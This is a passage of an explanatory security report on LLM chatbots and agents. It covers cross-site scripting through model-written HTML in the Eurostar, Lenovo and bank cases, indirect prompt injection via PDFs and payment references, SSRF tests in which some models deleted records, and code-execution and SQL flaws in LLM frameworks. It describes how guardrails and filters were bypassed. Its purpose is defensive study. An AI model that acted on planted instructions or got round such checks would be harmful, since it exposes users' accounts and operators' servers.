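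The rule is only text, which follows from how these systems work. The claim about imperfect training is well supported for the models in the table because they all answered some off-topic questions. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 0.1% of the plain questions, though a newer model might answer none.

A rule that rarely fails will probably fail if someone tries often enough to break it. If each attempt independently had a 2.9% chance of success, the average failure rate McCauley and colleagues found for topic rules, someone would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding within 24 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once may keep refusing it. But someone who changes the wording gets a partly fresh chance each time, and the burger chain can slow them down only by limiting how many messages they send.

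The argument is sound if "secure" means reliable against a persistent person. The reply is that a burger chain doesn't need its bot to refuse Python requests that reliably. If the bot has no power to do harm and its replies appear only as plain text, a lapse matters very little, and turning away a customer may well be worse. On this view, the chain should write a clear rule, accept that it will sometimes fail, and cap the length and number of replies so that nobody can run up a large bill.

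Lei and colleagues take the stricter view that an assistant has "fundamentally lost control" if it answers a forbidden but harmless question, and that such a failure is a warning of more serious ones. Their experiment gives this some support, since one lapse made further off-topic answers more likely in several models. But they measured only answers to exam questions, not whether the assistant also became more likely to misuse a tool or reveal private data.

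The results from McCauley and colleagues also suggest that a model's obedience to one kind of rule poorly predicts its obedience to another. The models that nearly always kept to a topic obeyed a ban on tool calls only about half the time, so a burger bot that refuses every request for Python could still make tool calls it was told not to make.

The tolerant reply is therefore better for the burger bot while it has only its three narrow tools. It would no longer be adequate if the chain let the bot issue refunds and relied on rules in the system prompt to determine who deserved one.

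## When the bot's answer runs in a web browser

The burger chain can tolerate an occasional Python script because its chat window shows the script as plain text. Many chat windows also show bold type, lists and clickable links. Some do this by inserting the model's reply into the page as HTML, which makes the page a sink.

### How a reply becomes a script

Suppose the chain wants its bot to link to the allergen list. The easiest way is to tell the model to write its replies in HTML and have the chat page insert them as they arrive. The browser then can't distinguish the model's HTML from the HTML the chain's developers wrote. If a reply contains active content, meaning markup that makes the browser run a program, the browser runs that program as though the chain had published it.

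Browsers limit what a script can do mainly according to the site whose page it runs in. A script on an unrelated website can't read the chain's pages, but a script running in those pages can read and change them and send requests to the chain's servers. The browser normally attaches the viewer's login to those requests, usually as a session cookie, a small piece of data that the site issues at sign-in and then accepts in place of a password. If the script can also read the cookie and send it elsewhere, whoever receives it may be able to use the account from their own computer.

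A chatbot answer that runs as code in a web browser is a case of cross-site scripting (XSS), a flaw much older than chatbots in which text supplied by one party runs as a script in another person's browser session. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) argues that the flaw usually still lies in a page that renders untrusted content, not in the model. In ordinary XSS, the attacker submits the markup and the site can catch it on arrival, but in an LLM application the model generates the dangerous text, as *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) points out. A check on the user's message can therefore miss markup that doesn't exist until the model replies.

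The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, calls the general fault "improper output handling". Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines this as failing to sufficiently validate, sanitise and handle a model's output before it passes to other components. The entry covers browsers, command shells and databases.

The entry ranked fifth in the 2025 list and dropped to tenth in the edition OWASP (2026) published in August, the largest fall on the list. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from a web security company, a vote among practitioners determines three-quarters of the ranking and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents determines the rest. Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent, rather than to this one shrinking. That may be right, but the ranking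 isn't enough to tell. A chat page that renders raw HTML has the flaw regardless of the entry's rank.

### A script that runs only for the person who asked

Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator, had a bot on its website that answered general questions. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners tested it under Eurostar's programme for reporting flaws. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes his account at length. Eurostar had instructed the model to reply in HTML so that it could link to help articles, and the chat window rendered those replies without sanitising them. Donald got the model to return other markup, and the browser rendered that too.

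The bot had a filter that checked messages before they reached the model. But the server didn't properly verify the conversation history that the visitor's browser sent back with each message, so Donald could steer the model with text that the filter had never approved. The ACTION AI Institute at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined 20 chatbot plugins and found that eight of them, used on more than 1,500 websites, also fail to verify the chat history.

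Donald used harmless examples and demonstrated only self-XSS, in which the script runs in the browser of the person who asked for it. To harm someone else this way, an attacker would have to persuade them to paste the attacker's text into their own chat. Eurostar's server also accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages. Donald inferred that an attacker might have been able to do worse by getting markup replayed in another customer's chat, but did not run that attack from start to finish.

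In City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar responded that the bot had no access to other systems and that a customer login protects all data. This is a good response to the concern that the bot might look up somebody's booking, but a weaker one to XSS. A script in a page uses the viewer's access, not the bot's, and a login doesn't protect against a script that runs after the viewer has logged in. The risk to customers would depend on whether the chat window was isolated from their account pages, which is unclear from Eurostar's response.

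Pen Test Partners reported the flaws on 11 June 2025 and published them in December. Willing writes that the firm confirmed the repairs before publishing. But SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) quotes Donald as writing that the firm didn't know how Eurostar had fixed the flaws or whether it had fully fixed all of them. Donald recommended validating the identifiers on the server and no longer rendering the model's responses directly as HTML.

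### A script stored for a support worker

A script saved in a conversation can run again when a support worker opens the conversation, as in the earlier refund console example. This is stored XSS, which is more serious than self-XSS because support workers can usually see other customers' records.

Lenovo had this flaw in Lena, a customer service bot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how a single message led Lena to write a reply containing active content. A browser that displayed the reply sent the viewer's session cookies to an outside server. Lenovo's system saved the reply in the conversation history, so the same thing happened whenever someone opened the conversation, including a support worker who took it over.

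Cybernews reports that the researchers captured session cookies and that a transfer to a human agent also exposed the agent's cookies. It describes the second step only in general terms, without recounting what happened with any particular agent, so the evidence for that step is somewhat weaker. Lenovo did not dispute the account and acknowledged an XSS vulnerability in its statement.

The researchers inferred the rest. They expected that a stolen cookie would let an attacker into the support system to read other customers' chats, which is plausible unless Lenovo ties each session to a particular device. They also suggested that an attacker might run system commands and move through Lenovo's network, but they did not try it. This is their weakest claim, because browsers normally prevent a page's script from running commands on the computer. An attacker would need to exploit a second flaw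 or persuade a support worker to install something.

According to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*, the researchers found and reported the flaw on 22 July 2025, and Lenovo acknowledged the report on 6 August and mitigated the flaw by 18 August. Lenovo mentioned "corrective actions" without describing them.

Support consoles have the same problem with material that no model wrote. *CVE-2025-8349* (2025), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in Tawk Live Chat that could let a script inside an uploaded PDF run when other users opened the file. Securing only the model's replies would not fix this flaw.

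### A script planted in data that another customer's bot reads

An attacker can also use indirect prompt injection to reach people who never share a conversation with the attacker. The victim's own bot then sends the script to the victim's browser in its reply.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes such a flaw at the unnamed bank that the security firm uses for its own business. The bank had introduced an assistant that could read customer data and take actions such as adding a beneficiary. Within two minutes of trying it, a researcher found that the chat page would run a script contained in a reply. The firm then showed that a script could send requests to the bank's systems with the customer's login and pass the result to an outside server. The test retrieved only the user's email address.

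At that point only customers who attacked themselves were at risk, so the researchers looked for ways in from outside and demonstrated two:

- A PDF from a third party, such as an invoice. When the customer uploaded the PDF and asked the assistant to add the beneficiary named in it, the script ran in the customer's session.
- The reference text on a bank transfer. Anyone who can send the customer money can write one, and the assistant reads it when the customer asks about transactions.

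The payment route is more alarming because the customer doesn't have to open or upload anything. Payment references are short, and the payment system restricts their characters, so they would be a very unlikely way to attack an ordinary banking page. Those limits didn't protect the assistant's page, because the model writes new text based on what it reads.

The demonstration of the payment route was incomplete. The researchers were using live banking systems and didn't want to send many test payments, so in their video the customer's own message repeats some of the attacker's instructions. The video shows that text from a payment reference can run in the customer's session. It doesn't show that an innocent request to list the month's transactions is enough to trigger this, although Positive Security says so in its summary.

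Positive Security wrote that the bank's multi-factor authentication was the only remaining barrier to something like emptying the account, but it did not try to move any money. The bank's system also forwarded one of the test conversations to a human agent, but the researchers didn't test whether the script would have run on the agent's side too.

The firm reported the flaw on 13 July 2026. The bank acknowledged the report two days later, at 14:06, and by 16:34 it believed it had fixed the flaw. In a quick retest that afternoon, the assistant's replies seemed to always arrive encoded, so the browser displayed any markup as text.

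A chatbot module for Drupal, a widely used system for running websites, had the same kind of flaw as the bank's assistant. The project's security advisory of 2 September, *AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026), describes XSS that an attacker could trigger by placing a prompt injection in a site's editorial content. Drupal rated the flaw "moderately critical", partly because the attacker first needs a way to get text into that content.

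### Whether the Eurostar findings crossed a boundary

The developer mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing LLM applications, argues that most of what Pen Test Partners published wasn't a vulnerability. In this view, a vulnerability requires both a crossed security boundary, such as code running in another user's session, and demonstrated harm. Donald reached nobody else's data and took no unauthorised action. Getting past the guardrail only let Donald steer a bot that had no privileged tools, and the system prompt Donald extracted was not much of a secret, since Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own consumer apps.

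mldangelo still calls the unsanitised HTML a real web bug that Eurostar should fix, but one of low severity. HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report flaws, likewise excludes self-XSS unless it affects other accounts.

mldangelo also lists the findings that would have changed this verdict, including a script that runs in another user's session or in a support console. Lenovo's flaw meets that standard if Cybernews's account of the agents' cookies is accurate. The bank's flaw meets it through the PDF alone. Positive Security played both attacker and victim, but the author of an invoice has no right to act inside the recipient's bank account, and the script could do so.

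The objection is correct about what Donald demonstrated, but rendering a bot's HTML is not always a minor fault. All three companies made essentially the same error. The harm differed because Lenovo's staff opened customers' chats and the bank's assistant read text from strangers. Donald showed two of the three conditions for a breach, steering and a sink. The Lenovo and bank researchers also showed the third, authority that the attacker lacked.

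A company can easily misjudge this. The bank first classified the report as a flaw "scoped only to your user", and therefore of no use against other customers. Positive Security had also considered the flaw mostly self-XSS before trying documents and payments, so a finding of self-XSS may only mean that nobody has tested the other routes yet.

An outside tester often can't check whether one visitor's chat reaches another person's browser without touching other people's data, but the operator can. Eurostar could have checked whether its server ever replayed one visitor's chat to another, or whether staff read the transcripts in a browser. Donald's main concern was what would happen once the bot handled personal data or account details. That is a good reason to fix the page early, but it isn't evidence that anyone was in danger in 2025.

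### How much depends on the model

In all three cases the model had to write the markup first, so an operator might hope to solve the problem by choosing a model that refuses to write it. The study by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian gives some indirect evidence. It describes eight classic web flaws that an attacker could reach through a language model, including XSS, but its experiment covers only server-side request forgery, in which an outsider induces a server to send requests to places the outsider can't reach. Its discussion of XSS is based on an earlier case in DeepSeek's chat page.

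The researchers built TicketOracle, a mock concert website with a bot whose single tool fetches any web address the model supplies. The site has an administrative interface that accepts requests only from the server itself, so the bot's tool can reach it but a visitor can't. They deliberately left out any check on the addresses. In April 2026, they tried four direct attacks on seven models, ten times each. The attacks probed for running services, read user records, deleted records, and made a change that produced no visible answer.

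Of the 280 direct attempts, 143 succeeded, and the results depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.3 70B complied all 40 times, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Gemini 3 Pro Preview refused to probe for services but deleted records in all ten attempts. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Llama 3.3 would have raised the number of successful attacks from 0 to 40 out of 40, with no other change to the site.

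The researchers next added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt and told the models to refuse everything else. This stopped every direct attack. They also tested an indirect attack, in which a planted concert review carried the instructions and an innocent customer asked about the concert. With the stricter prompt, that attack's success rate fell from five in ten to none for GPT-oss 120B but rose from six in ten to ten in ten for Llama 3.3. The other five models resisted it under both prompts.

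Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the stricter prompt amplified the attack on Llama. Their evidence is weak because the planted review in the second test included extra text aimed at the new rule, so the rise may come from a better attack rather than the rule. The ten attempts also took place within one conversation, so they are not independent trials. The result does show that a written list of permitted addresses failed completely against one planted review.

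These attacks worked through a tool call, without any markup, so the percentages don't carry over to XSS. Still, they give an operator little reason to rely on the model's refusals when the operator's own software can make the reply harmless. The researchers suggest a prompt rule against producing HTML or JavaScript, but only as a first guardrail. They consider checks in the application more important because those work whether or not the model complies.

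### Repairing the page

Output encoding is the most direct fix. Just before a page displays a reply, the software replaces characters that have special meaning in HTML with codes that the browser shows as ordinary characters. A customer who asks for a script then sees its text, and the browser doesn't run it. The burger bot mostly needs to show names and prices, so its operator can encode everything and lose very little.

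Text that is safe in the body of a page may not be safe inside a link's address or a database query, so both OWASP and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advise developers to choose an encoding based on where the text will go.

If the chain wants bold type and lists, it can use a sanitiser, a program that removes all markup except a short list of harmless formatting. A list of what to allow is safer than a list of what to block, because developers can't foresee every form active content might take. The bank's filters blocked some of Positive Security's attempts and missed others.

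Images and links need further limits before they belong on the list. A browser fetches images automatically, and an image's address can carry private data to whoever runs the server it points to, even without a script. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 entry now explicitly covers pages that fetch outside resources this way. A link can lead to a fake login page. The chain could avoid both problems by having the model choose from a fixed set of help pages and having the chain's own software build the link.

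A content security policy limits the damage if active content still gets through. It is a set of rules, sent by the website with the page, that set where the browser may load scripts, images and other material from, and whether it may run scripts written directly into the page. The bank had no such policy, so the researchers' script could load more code from an outside server and send data back. A strict policy would probably have stopped the attack as demonstrated.

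However, a content security policy can have gaps. *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had fixed a flaw that let a malicious shared link run code in a signed-in user's session and read private conversations. ChatGPT had both a content security policy and an isolated frame for displaying generated pages. *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) explains that researchers at Parameter Labs combined several weaknesses to get around both. A policy is therefore a poor substitute for encoding, which stops the script from running in the first place.

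Every page that displays a conversation needs these protections, including the support console. Cybernews recommends sanitising content before storing it, which helps with new chats but leaves any markup already in the archive. Encoding content when it is displayed covers both old and new chats. The server should also check that each conversation belongs to the person requesting it, which would prevent the replay that Donald feared at Eurostar.

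A site can also mark its session cookies as unreadable to scripts. This would have prevented the cookie theft that Cybernews demonstrated at Lenovo, but not the bank attack, in which the script sent its requests from inside the customer's open session without reading a cookie.

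## When the application runs the model's code on its own servers

Suppose the burger chain adds a nutrition calculator to its website, and a customer asks how many calories there are in three cheeseburgers and two portions of fries. Models can get sums wrong, so the developer has the model write a line of Python, runs it on the chain's server and shows the customer the result. The customer sees only a question box, but anyone who can influence the code the model writes can influence what runs on the server.

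*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of AI risks from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), gives much the same example, a web application that has a model turn maths questions into code and then executes it. OWASP includes "Unexpected Code Execution" in its separate list of risks for AI agents.

In this design, the developer intends the model to write code, but not necessarily the code it ends up writing. The interpreter will run any program, even if the developer expects only a sum. The design therefore supplies a sink, and it often supplies authority too, because the server may hold a database password or the API key used to bill model usage. When it does, an attacker only needs to steer what the model writes.

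### How the interpreter gets there

Many developers build such features with a framework, a library of ready-made parts for LLM applications. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. The web page sends the question to the framework, which inserts it into a prompt template for generating code. The model returns the code, the framework executes it, and the page displays the result.

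A developer can add all this with one function call. LangChain, one of the most popular frameworks, has a function for asking questions about a table of data. At the time of the study, that function included a tool for running Python, so a developer could add an interpreter to an application without realising it. "RCE" in the paper's title stands for remote code execution, which means an outsider can run programs on someone else's machine.

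### What LangChain, PandasAI and Vanna.AI changed

Researchers have reported flaws of this kind in several frameworks since 2023. Each flaw has a CVE number, the public identifier for a known security flaw. The fixes varied considerably.

In LangChain, a chain is a fixed sequence of steps. Its maths chain answered arithmetic questions by having the model translate them into Python, which LangChain then ran (CVE-2023-29374). The maintainers replaced the Python interpreter with NumExpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions. This was a sensible repair because a calculator needs little beyond arithmetic. But NumExpr used Python's evaluation function and wasn't built for hostile input, which led to a second flaw (CVE-2023-39631). NumExpr's developers then added a check on the expressions it accepts.

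LangChain's PALChain handled longer word problems by having the model write a short program with several steps. Liu and colleagues found that LangChain executed the program without checking it (CVE-2023-36095). A calculator library couldn't replace Python because the feature needed variables and intermediate steps, so the maintainers added checks on the generated program and moved the chain into a package for experimental features. Two later flaws, CVE-2023-44467 and CVE-2024-27444, let attackers bypass those checks. After a further report, LangChain required developers to opt in before it would run model-written Python.

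The PandasAI library lets people ask questions about a table, such as how many rows it has. It puts each question into a template that describes the table and asks the model for Python code to work out the answer. Its developers wrote their own sandbox to restrict the keywords and functions that the code could use. Liu and colleagues bypassed it in version 0.8.0 and again in 0.8.1 (CVE-2023-39660 and CVE-2023-39661). PandasAI later added the option of running the code in a separate container.

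**Vanna.AI** is a library that uses a database to answer plain-language questions. The model writes a database query and can then write Python code to chart the results. The security company JFrog reported that someone asking a question could get Vanna to run other Python code through the charting step (CVE-2024-5565), and Liu and colleagues reported a flaw in the same question function (CVE-2024-5826). Vanna's maintainer responded with a guide that advised developers to isolate the charting code, which left each developer who used the library to make the repair.

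The maths chain's fix was the most thorough in principle, because it removed the general-purpose interpreter. PALChain and PandasAI kept Python and tried to detect harmful programs, which is difficult because Python offers many ways to do the same thing.

### Tracing outside input to an interpreter

Security researchers look for such flaws with taint analysis, which follows untrusted data through a program. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner for Python applications that works in four steps, which would apply to the calorie calculator like this:

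1. Mark the sources. The customer's question comes from outside, so the scanner labels it as tainted.
2. Follow the data. The question goes into a prompt, the model returns a line of Python, and the application stores that line in a variable.
3. Look for cleaning. A check that allows only numbers and arithmetic signs would make the line much safer, so the scanner reduces its confidence that there is a flaw.
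4. See whether tainted data reaches a sink. Here the application passes the line to the interpreter, so the scanner reports a possible flaw.

In ordinary software, a scanner can complete the second step by reading the code of each function that handles the data, but it can't do this with a model. Xu, Cheng and colleagues give three reasons in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026): the model contains no readable program connecting its input to its output; it may copy, summarise or ignore the input; and the same input can have a different effect in a different prompt.

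Established scanners such as CodeQL and Semgrep don't treat a model's reply as tainted, so they stop tracking untrusted input at that point. A scanner could instead treat every reply as tainted by everything in the prompt. Xu and colleagues tested this on 353 pairs, each consisting of one input to a prompt and one dangerous operation later in the program. Reviewers judged that an attacker could use the input to reach the operation in 110 pairs. Treating every reply as tainted caught all 110 but also raised 243 false alarms, so only 31.2% of the warnings were correct.

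The paper's own system, PRISM, first has several models label how each input shows up in the reply, for example as a copied phrase, a yes-or-no decision or nothing at all. If an input has no visible effect, PRISM drops it. Another model then checks whether the reply can reach the dangerous operation. The best version caught 93.6% of the real paths, and 72.5% of its warnings were correct.

Most of the improvement probably came from the second step, because the labels ruled out only 7% of inputs in the researchers' larger collection. The labels do help rank the danger, though. Reviewers found a real path in 85.2% of cases where an input shaped program code in the reply, but in none of the 11 pairs where the model had only written a general summary.

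*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead measures attention, which determines how much a model draws on each part of its input as it writes. A model can read an input without using it, so the researchers trained Sightline on labelled examples to tell the difference. They tested it on four open models with prompts from 2,103 groups of related code repositories. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs never affected the output. Sightline correctly dropped between 43.9% and 65.6% of these when set to wrongly drop about 1% of the inputs that did affect the output.

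This makes the second step more precise, but it doesn't show that an application is safe. In the calorie calculator, the customer's question is supposed to affect the code, so even a perfect analysis would report a path to the interpreter. The developer would have to decide whether the checks along that path are strong enough.

### What the scanners found

LLMSmith, from Liu, Deng and colleagues' study, is the oldest of three tools that researchers built to look for these flaws. It searches a framework's code for chains of calls that lead from a function developers would use to one that executes code. It found 51 such chains in 11 frameworks, and the researchers confirmed 20 vulnerabilities. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and the other let an attacker read and write files.

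The researchers then tested 51 applications that seemed likely to have these flaws. They ran their own code on 16, including 14 where they took full control of the server. A seventeenth was open to attack through its database queries. Of the 34 they couldn't break into, about 13 malfunctioned during the test and ten had no ability to run code. The researchers had picked applications that probably contained an interpreter, so the success rate of one in three is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

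*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentFuzz, which tests running applications by fuzzing, or feeding them many varied inputs and watching what happens. AgentFuzz first locates the sinks in the code, and a model writes ordinary-language requests meant to lead the application towards them. AgentFuzz then keeps rewording the most promising requests until harmless test data reaches a sink or time runs out.

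The researchers ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source applications with 828 sinks in total, for up to five minutes per sink. It reported 34 flaws in 14 applications, and all were real. On the same applications, LLMSmith found ten of those flaws and raised 332 false alarms. AgentFuzz was more precise because it reported a flaw only after its test data had reached a sink.

AgentFuzz's reported detection rate of 97% is less informative, because the researchers measured it only against flaws that at least one of the two tools had found. They also checked 83 of the sinks that AgentFuzz had passed as safe and found one real flaw. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws in total, although one case is a poor basis for an estimate. It found nothing in PandasAI or Vanna, which is weak evidence that their repairs work.

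*TaintP2X*, by He, Wang and colleagues, came next, in April 2026. It starts taint analysis at the model's output and uses a second model to discard paths that an outsider can't influence or that already have adequate checks. Of 35 known flaws, TaintP2X found 27, LLMSmith 17 and AgentFuzz 7. Those totals overstate TaintP2X's lead, because the other two tools couldn't analyse many of the cases. The table counts only the cases each tool could analyse.

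| Type of flaw | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz | TaintP2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 17 of 22 | 3 of 4 | 18 of 22 |
| Database queries | None analysed | 3 of 3 | 4 of 7 |
| Reading or writing files | None analysed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Server-side request forgery | None analysed | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |

TaintP2X was barely better than LLMSmith at finding flaws that allow code execution, but it also covered flaws involving files, database queries and web requests, and it didn't need a working copy of each application.

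That also let the researchers scan 4,772 public code repositories. TaintP2X reported 101 paths from a model's output to a sink in 75 projects, and 74 of the paths led to code or command execution. Someone still has to check these paths, since about two-thirds of the system's final warnings were correct in the paper's breakdown of the scan. The researchers sent 40 reports to developers, who had confirmed seven and fixed five by publication. Some of the other 33 may also be correct, since maintainers often take a long time to answer.

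### How many flaws depend on the model

The scanners looked for flaws that pass through a model, so their results can't show how common such flaws are among all flaws in LLM software. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, instead collected 2,888 published vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components. Five researchers then read the records to decide what part, if any, a language model played in each.

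The LiLCVE dataset contains 116 flaws. An attacker can exploit 75 of them without the model doing anything, for example by sending an ordinary web request that reads the wrong file. The other 41 require the model to act. In 20 of those (17% of the dataset and 49% of the flaws that need the model), the application runs code or an expression that the model wrote. Another seven involve database queries that the model wrote.

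The 41 flaws were also more severe than the rest. Just over half were rated "critical", the highest severity, as might be expected of flaws that often let an outsider run programs on a server. But people chose to look for and report these flaws in open-source components, often for a reward, so they don't show what share of companies' own bots have a hidden interpreter.

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found a similar pattern in 295 GitHub security advisories. Code injection was the most frequent type of weakness, with 24 occurrences, but the advisories covered 99 types in all. The developers had made familiar coding mistakes, such as passing untrusted text to an interpreter, in software that now included an LLM. The study found no new kind of mistake specific to LLMs.

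### Generated database queries

Having a model write SQL instead of Python normally limits what its code can do, but it may still expose the most valuable thing on the server, the database tables. A SQL query normally works on those tables, while a Python program can open files, contact other computers and start other programs.

Suppose the burger chain lets customers ask about their past orders, and the model writes a query for each question. When a customer asks about last week's orders, a correct query selects the orders from that week with that customer's number. If the model leaves out the customer number, the query returns everyone's orders from that week. An attacker might cause this on purpose, but the model could also make the mistake on its own. The faulty query contains no suspicious command, and a manager might have good reason to run the same one. Software that checks only the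 query's text can't determine whether it is allowed, because that depends on who is asking.

Developers usually protect websites by keeping a fixed command separate from the visitor's input. That doesn't help here either, because the model writes the command itself.

*Prompt to SQL Injections in LLM Integrated Web Applications Risks and Defenses* examined applications built with LangChain and LlamaIndex, another popular framework. The study tested seven models, demonstrated the risk across them, and found flaws of this type in five real applications. Liu, Deng and colleagues mention two defences that earlier research had proposed:

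- Restricting the database account. If the account can only read, the model's query can't change or delete an order. It can still read the wrong customer's orders unless the database also limits which rows the account may see.
- Rewriting the query. Before the query runs, the application's own software changes it so that it can draw only on rows the person may see. This deals with the missing condition directly, but the software has to handle every form of query the model might write.

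Some databases also let a query do more than read and change rows. In LlamaIndex, a query written by the model could make the SQLite database create files on the server (CVE-2024-12911). Ma and colleagues used this flaw to test automated repair by an AI system. Its patch searched each query for forbidden words, which blocked the attack but also rejected harmless queries that contained one of those words as part of a name. LlamaIndex's developers had instead used SQLite's built-in permission check, which blocks the dangerous operation itself and still allows ordinary reading.

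### How well the defences worked

Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that developers of these applications tended to rely mainly on prompts telling the model to refuse dangerous requests, even where a check in the code would have been suitable. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for example, told the model to reject any request with potential security risks. To test these defences, the researchers replaced the harmless test data in their 34 findings with harmful code. They succeeded every time, although in 14 cases they first had to get around the model's refusals.

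Home-made restrictions on the code did no better in that study. Five of the 34 flaws required escaping a restricted environment, and the researchers succeeded in all five cases. He and colleagues found a similar weakness in an add-on for ComfyUI, a program for building AI workflows. The add-on blocked a list of dangerous Python functions, but the list was incomplete, and the researchers could still write a file to the server.

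Checks that let through only certain kinds of input, such as whole numbers, held up better. Four of the 83 sinks in AgentFuzz's follow-up sample had such checks, and the researchers judged all four secure. One of the applications, BiSheng, still used a Python function that can run code, but it accepted only specific numeric values. The calorie calculator could use a check of this kind, but a tool that draws any chart a user might want could not, because it needs much more of the language.

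Some applications in the LLMSmith study used Pyodide, a version of Python that runs in a web browser, to run the generated code on the user's computer instead of the server. This removes the danger to the server, but the page still has to keep one customer's code out of another customer's session. Pyodide supports fewer libraries and can be slow to load the first time, and Liu, Deng and colleagues found that few applications used it. Containers on the server are the more common form of isolation.

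These studies count the flaws that researchers found or exploited. They don't compare the same application with and without each defence, so they can't show how much each defence reduces the risk. Ma and colleagues did measure how well AI systems repair the flaws afterwards, using 20 combinations of a repair tool and a model. A patch counted as a success only if it blocked several versions of the attack and left the feature working.

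On average, the combinations of tool and model repaired 25.8% of the flaws that depend on a model, 10.8 percentage points less than for the other flaws in the dataset. The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41 model-dependent flaws (53.7%), compared with 56.0% of the other flaws. The difficulty may therefore shrink as models improve, and GPT-5.2-Codex is no longer among the newest.

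Generated queries were much harder to repair than generated code. Across all the combinations, repairs succeeded on average for about 34% of the flaws that run code and 12% of those that run queries. The best combination fixed 15 of the 20 code flaws, but no combination fixed more than two of the seven query flaws. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate. Code flaws are probably easier to repair because a flaw that runs Python often involves one visible function call, which a repair tool can find and restrict. To repair a query flaw, the tool has to work out which data each person is allowed to see, and that rule may not be written anywhere near the query.

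## When code is the intended way to act

In the calorie calculator, the developer let the model write Python to get one sum right. A code agent, which relies on code much more, is an LLM system that acts by writing programs. Its software runs these programs, and they can call the operator's tools. Anthropic, OpenAI and the web infrastructure company Cloudflare all offer some version of this. An interpreter behind a chatbot may therefore be a deliberate design choice, and it can greatly reduce how much text the model has to read.

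### Comparing prices at 20 restaurants

Suppose the burger chain adds a tool that takes a branch number and returns that branch's menu, which is about 3,000 tokens long. A customer asks which of the city's 20 branches has the cheapest double cheeseburger, and the branch numbers are already in the conversation.

The model could request one menu at a time. The application would then call the model 21 times, once for each of the 20 requests and once for the answer. Because the application resends the conversation with each call, the model would read the first menu 20 times, the second 19 times, and so on, for a total of 210 menu readings, or 630,000 tokens. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, but the repeats would still add to the bill.

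The model could instead request all 20 menus in one response. This takes only two model calls, but the model still reads 60,000 tokens of menus and has to pick out the lowest price itself.

With an interpreter, the model could write this program, in which `branches` is the list of branch numbers:

```python
prices = []
for branch in branches:
    menu = get_menu(branch)
    prices.append((menu["Double cheeseburger"], branch))
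print(sorted(prices)[:3])
```

The program fetches each menu, keeps one price from it, and prints the three cheapest branches. The model reads only that last line.

| Method | Model calls | Menu lookups | Menu data the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One menu at a time | 21 | 20 | 630,000 tokens |
| All menus at once | 2 | 20 | 60,000 tokens |
| One program | 2 | 20 | About 50 tokens |

The program saves no model calls compared with requesting all the menus at once, but it cuts the data the model reads by more than 99.9%. It also sorts the prices exactly, while a model reading 20 menus might overlook one. The same method can keep private data away from the model. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of a program that copies customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into a sales database without the model reading them.

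The program also has a weakness, because it works only if every menu lists the burger under exactly the same name. If one branch calls it a "double cheese", the program stops with an error, whereas a model reading the menu would probably recognise the item. The model can read the error and write a better program, but that takes another call.

### From CodeAct to a standard feature

The approach goes back to CodeAct, a method in which every action the model takes is a piece of Python. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen et al., 2024) tested it with 17 models on 82 tasks that usually needed several tools, such as planning a trip. The best model, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text commands in a fixed format, and 52.4% with JSON tool calls. With code it also needed about two fewer turns per task.

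Code was the best format, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models, but Claude Instant solved 20.7% of the tasks with code and 31.7% with JSON. All 17 models are now very old.

*Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, September 2025) describes Cloudflare's version, which builds on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools. Cloudflare's software turns the tools' definitions into a programming interface and gives the model a single tool, which runs code written for that interface. Varda and Pai argue that models are better at writing this code than at calling tools directly because they have seen code from millions of real projects but only a small set of artificial tool calls. The explanation is plausible, but the post gives no success rates to support it.

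Anthropic described a similar design that November. Its example task was to copy a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales database, and using code reduced the tokens needed from 150,000 to 2,000. The agent in this illustration was connected to a very large number of tools, and much of the saving came from loading only the tool definitions the task required.

The same month, Anthropic launched programmatic tool calling, in which Claude writes a Python program that calls the developer's tools. The measured savings were smaller than in the illustration. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that average token use on complex research tasks fell 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of finding information rose from 25.6% to 28.5%.

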